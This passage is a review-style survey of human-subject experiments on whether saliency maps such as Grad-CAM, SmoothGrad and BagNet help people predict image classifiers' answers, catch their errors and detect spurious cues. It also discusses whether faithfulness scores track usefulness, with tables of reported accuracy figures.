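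The experiment had three tasks. In the first, a network separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network separated two families of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. In the third, participants had to predict when ResNet-50 would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Each task had about 30 people per group. One group trained with control maps that marked eye-catching parts of the photograph without using the network. The table gives each method's usefulness over all three rounds, and an asterisk shows where a method did significantly better than no maps.

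| Maps during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM's 1.34 is a large gain. On average, people predicted the husky network's answers correctly 82% of the time after training with Grad-CAM, compared with 62% without maps. No method helped with the foxes.

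Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not which feature the network responds to there. When a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, the feature is obvious, but when it highlights a fox's ear, people can't tell whether the network responds to the ear's shape, colour or size. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would have this limitation, so more faithful maps might not have helped with the foxes.

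### Spotting the model's errors

People also use explanations to decide whether to accept an answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In one task, workers saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM map for the network's top answer, but not the name of the species, and judged whether the answer was right. Workers accepted 72.4% of the correct answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

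In another task, workers saw maps for four possible species and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They chose correctly in 71.2% of cases when the network's answer was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. The maps therefore gave almost no help when the network was wrong, which is when a user would most need it.

Kim and colleagues also asked workers to identify which of the four species the network had chosen. One of the networks was BagNet, whose maps show nearly its whole calculation. BagNet always chooses the class whose map has the largest total, so in principle its maps contain the answer. Workers identified its choice in 50.4% of cases when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. With Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network, they identified the choice in 69.2% and 53.6% of cases. On ImageNet photographs, results for the two methods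 were within two percentage points of each other.

BagNet's maps are more faithful to BagNet than Grad-CAM's maps usually are to an ordinary network, but they were no easier to use. Kim and colleagues think this is because BagNet's maps for its leading classes look too alike to help people choose between those classes. The networks differed as well as the maps, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

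Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran a similar test with 320 people and included two comparison groups. Everyone saw a photograph, the network's answer and its confidence, and decided whether the answer was right. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the part of the image that keeps the network most confident. One comparison group saw a map from a separate program that marks the most striking object and doesn't use the network being explained. The other saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that most resembled the picture.

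| Shown with the answer and its confidence | Right on ImageNet photographs | Right on photographs of dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Striking-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These averages come from a deliberately difficult set of photographs, a third of which contained small alterations designed to fool the network. When the researchers left those out and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet, the heatmaps did better. People were right 84.8% of the time when they saw only the network's confidence, and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. But the striking-object map also outperformed the confidence alone, so part of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object, which a map can do without describing the network.

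Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 between people's accuracy and how well a heatmap matched a box around the object. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how well a map matched the object and people's confidence in the network's answer. Matching an outlined object is a measure of plausibility, so these results are little evidence about whether faithfulness helps, though some papers cite them to show that automatic scores don't predict usefulness.

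Examples may be a better aid than heatmaps for this kind of task. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) concludes that other forms of explanation usually outperformed saliency maps. The choice of examples also matters. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with examples chosen using the features behind a prediction. People shown the feature-guided examples rated wrong predictions as less correct (2.49 against 2.83, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations). The two groups rated correct predictions almost identically.

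Results with experts are less certain because the groups are small. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 machine-learning researchers, who were right 68.0% of the time with Grad-CAM and 76.7% with similar photographs. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could see the concepts behind a model's prediction were right 75% of the time, and those who also had saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time. This last difference could easily be due to chance (one-tailed p = 0.09).

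The 2024 review also describes a test in which saliency maps alone did not improve diagnostic accuracy, but maps together with the AI's predictions and scores did. The improvement may have come entirely from the predictions and scores, so a hospital that adds all three at once can't assume the maps helped.

### Finding a cue that nobody mentioned

People often recommend explanations for finding spurious cues that a model relies on, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers had trained some classifiers to rely on an artificial cue and warned only some participants that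 such cues might exist.

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a faulty classifier a median rating of 3, while people who saw only its predictions gave it a 4. The maps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. The warning changed neither median. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median rating of 2, had the warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

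SmoothGrad's result may not have been the participants' fault. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with an ideal map that marked only the cue. They used a measure of visual similarity on which random pictures score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. When the dog photographs had a visible tag, SmoothGrad scored 0.76 for a classifier that relied on the tag and 0.73 for a normal classifier that ignored it. A person who saw a bright tag on the map could hardly have known which classifier it came from. A more faithful method might well have helped.

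An earlier experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, had a similar result. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and judged which of two concepts was more important to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

These results seem to conflict with the husky experiment, where maps clearly helped people with a network that relied on the background. Differences between the tasks could explain this. The husky participants saw the network's answers to 15 photographs and had to work out a rule that would predict the next ones. Someone who looks at a few maps and gives an overall rating has less reason to search for a rule. The size of the background may also have mattered, since snow or grass can fill much of a photograph.

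*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view of some explanations' ability to reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to score different kinds of explainer on it. A faulty model's explanations must differ detectably from a normal model's, but that isn't enough, because a user with a single model has no normal version to compare it with and still has to notice the cue.

### Do faithfulness and human performance rise together?

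Few studies have measured faithfulness and human performance on the same maps. Colin and colleagues did, calculating a deletion score for every method in their experiments. They found no clear relationship between that score and usefulness, except perhaps a weak negative one. The least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks had some of the best deletion scores.

The negative relationship between faithfulness and usefulness may come from the maps' texture, so it doesn't show that faithful maps are less useful. Deletion favours scattered pixels over broad regions, and scattered pixels are harder to read. On the husky task, the most useful maps were also the simplest, as measured by how well their image files compressed. Deletion scores also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, as they did on the breast scans of Poolpol and colleagues, and six methods are too few to separate these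 influences.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation in a study with 166 people. Which method was best depended on whether they used ratings of trust, tasks that tested what people could do with the maps, or automatic scores. *ConEx* (2026) reports both faithfulness tests and a study with 58 people, but the participants matched and described highlighted concepts rather than predicting what the model would do, so the study doesn't link faithfulness to interpretability either.

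To isolate the effect of faithfulness, an experimenter has to change only the maps' accuracy. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, did this with artificial data. Each of their 200 participants saw curves that an AI supposedly sorted into two classes. A curve belonged to class A if a particular stretch contained an added peak, and to class B if it contained an added valley. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so the relevant stretch was hard to find without help.

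A heatmap marked the stretch of each curve that determined its class. For one group it covered the stretch completely, and for the others the researchers moved it sideways so that the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same. Participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
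|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

This experiment is the best evidence that faithfulness can matter to a reader. Increasing overlap from 70% to 100% raised accuracy by 14.6 points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), or about three quarters of a standard deviation. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher at 100% overlap than at 85%, but the interval ran from -1.7 to 14.8, so it's unclear whether that increase in overlap helps.

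Baer and colleagues interpret the pattern as a threshold, because accuracy hardly changed between 55% and 70% overlap. A simpler explanation is that accuracy at 70% overlap was already 54.4%, so it could hardly fall further before reaching the 50% expected from guessing. The data don't rule out a steady decline in accuracy as overlap falls from 100%, until people are nearly guessing.

Even perfect maps helped only some people. In the group with full overlap, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others scored close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the right pattern afterwards. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or found the rule hard to put into words.

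The experiment is also far from ordinary use. It used no real network, and the rule involved a single stretch of the curve. Every group had a heatmap, so the results don't show how people would have done without one. It measured faithfulness as overlap with a known answer, which nobody has for a real photograph. A 15-point difference in overlap can't be translated into a difference in deletion area or in correlation with an occlusion map.

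People's own ratings were a poor guide to what they had learned. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did little better than guessing. With full overlap, 59% agreed, and this was the only group whose ratings were clearly related to accuracy, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.43.

This is a problem for the many studies that rely on ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked the maps of four methods from most to least helpful. Such ratings can show which maps people like, but to find out whether the maps taught them anything, researchers need to have the same participants predict the model's answers.
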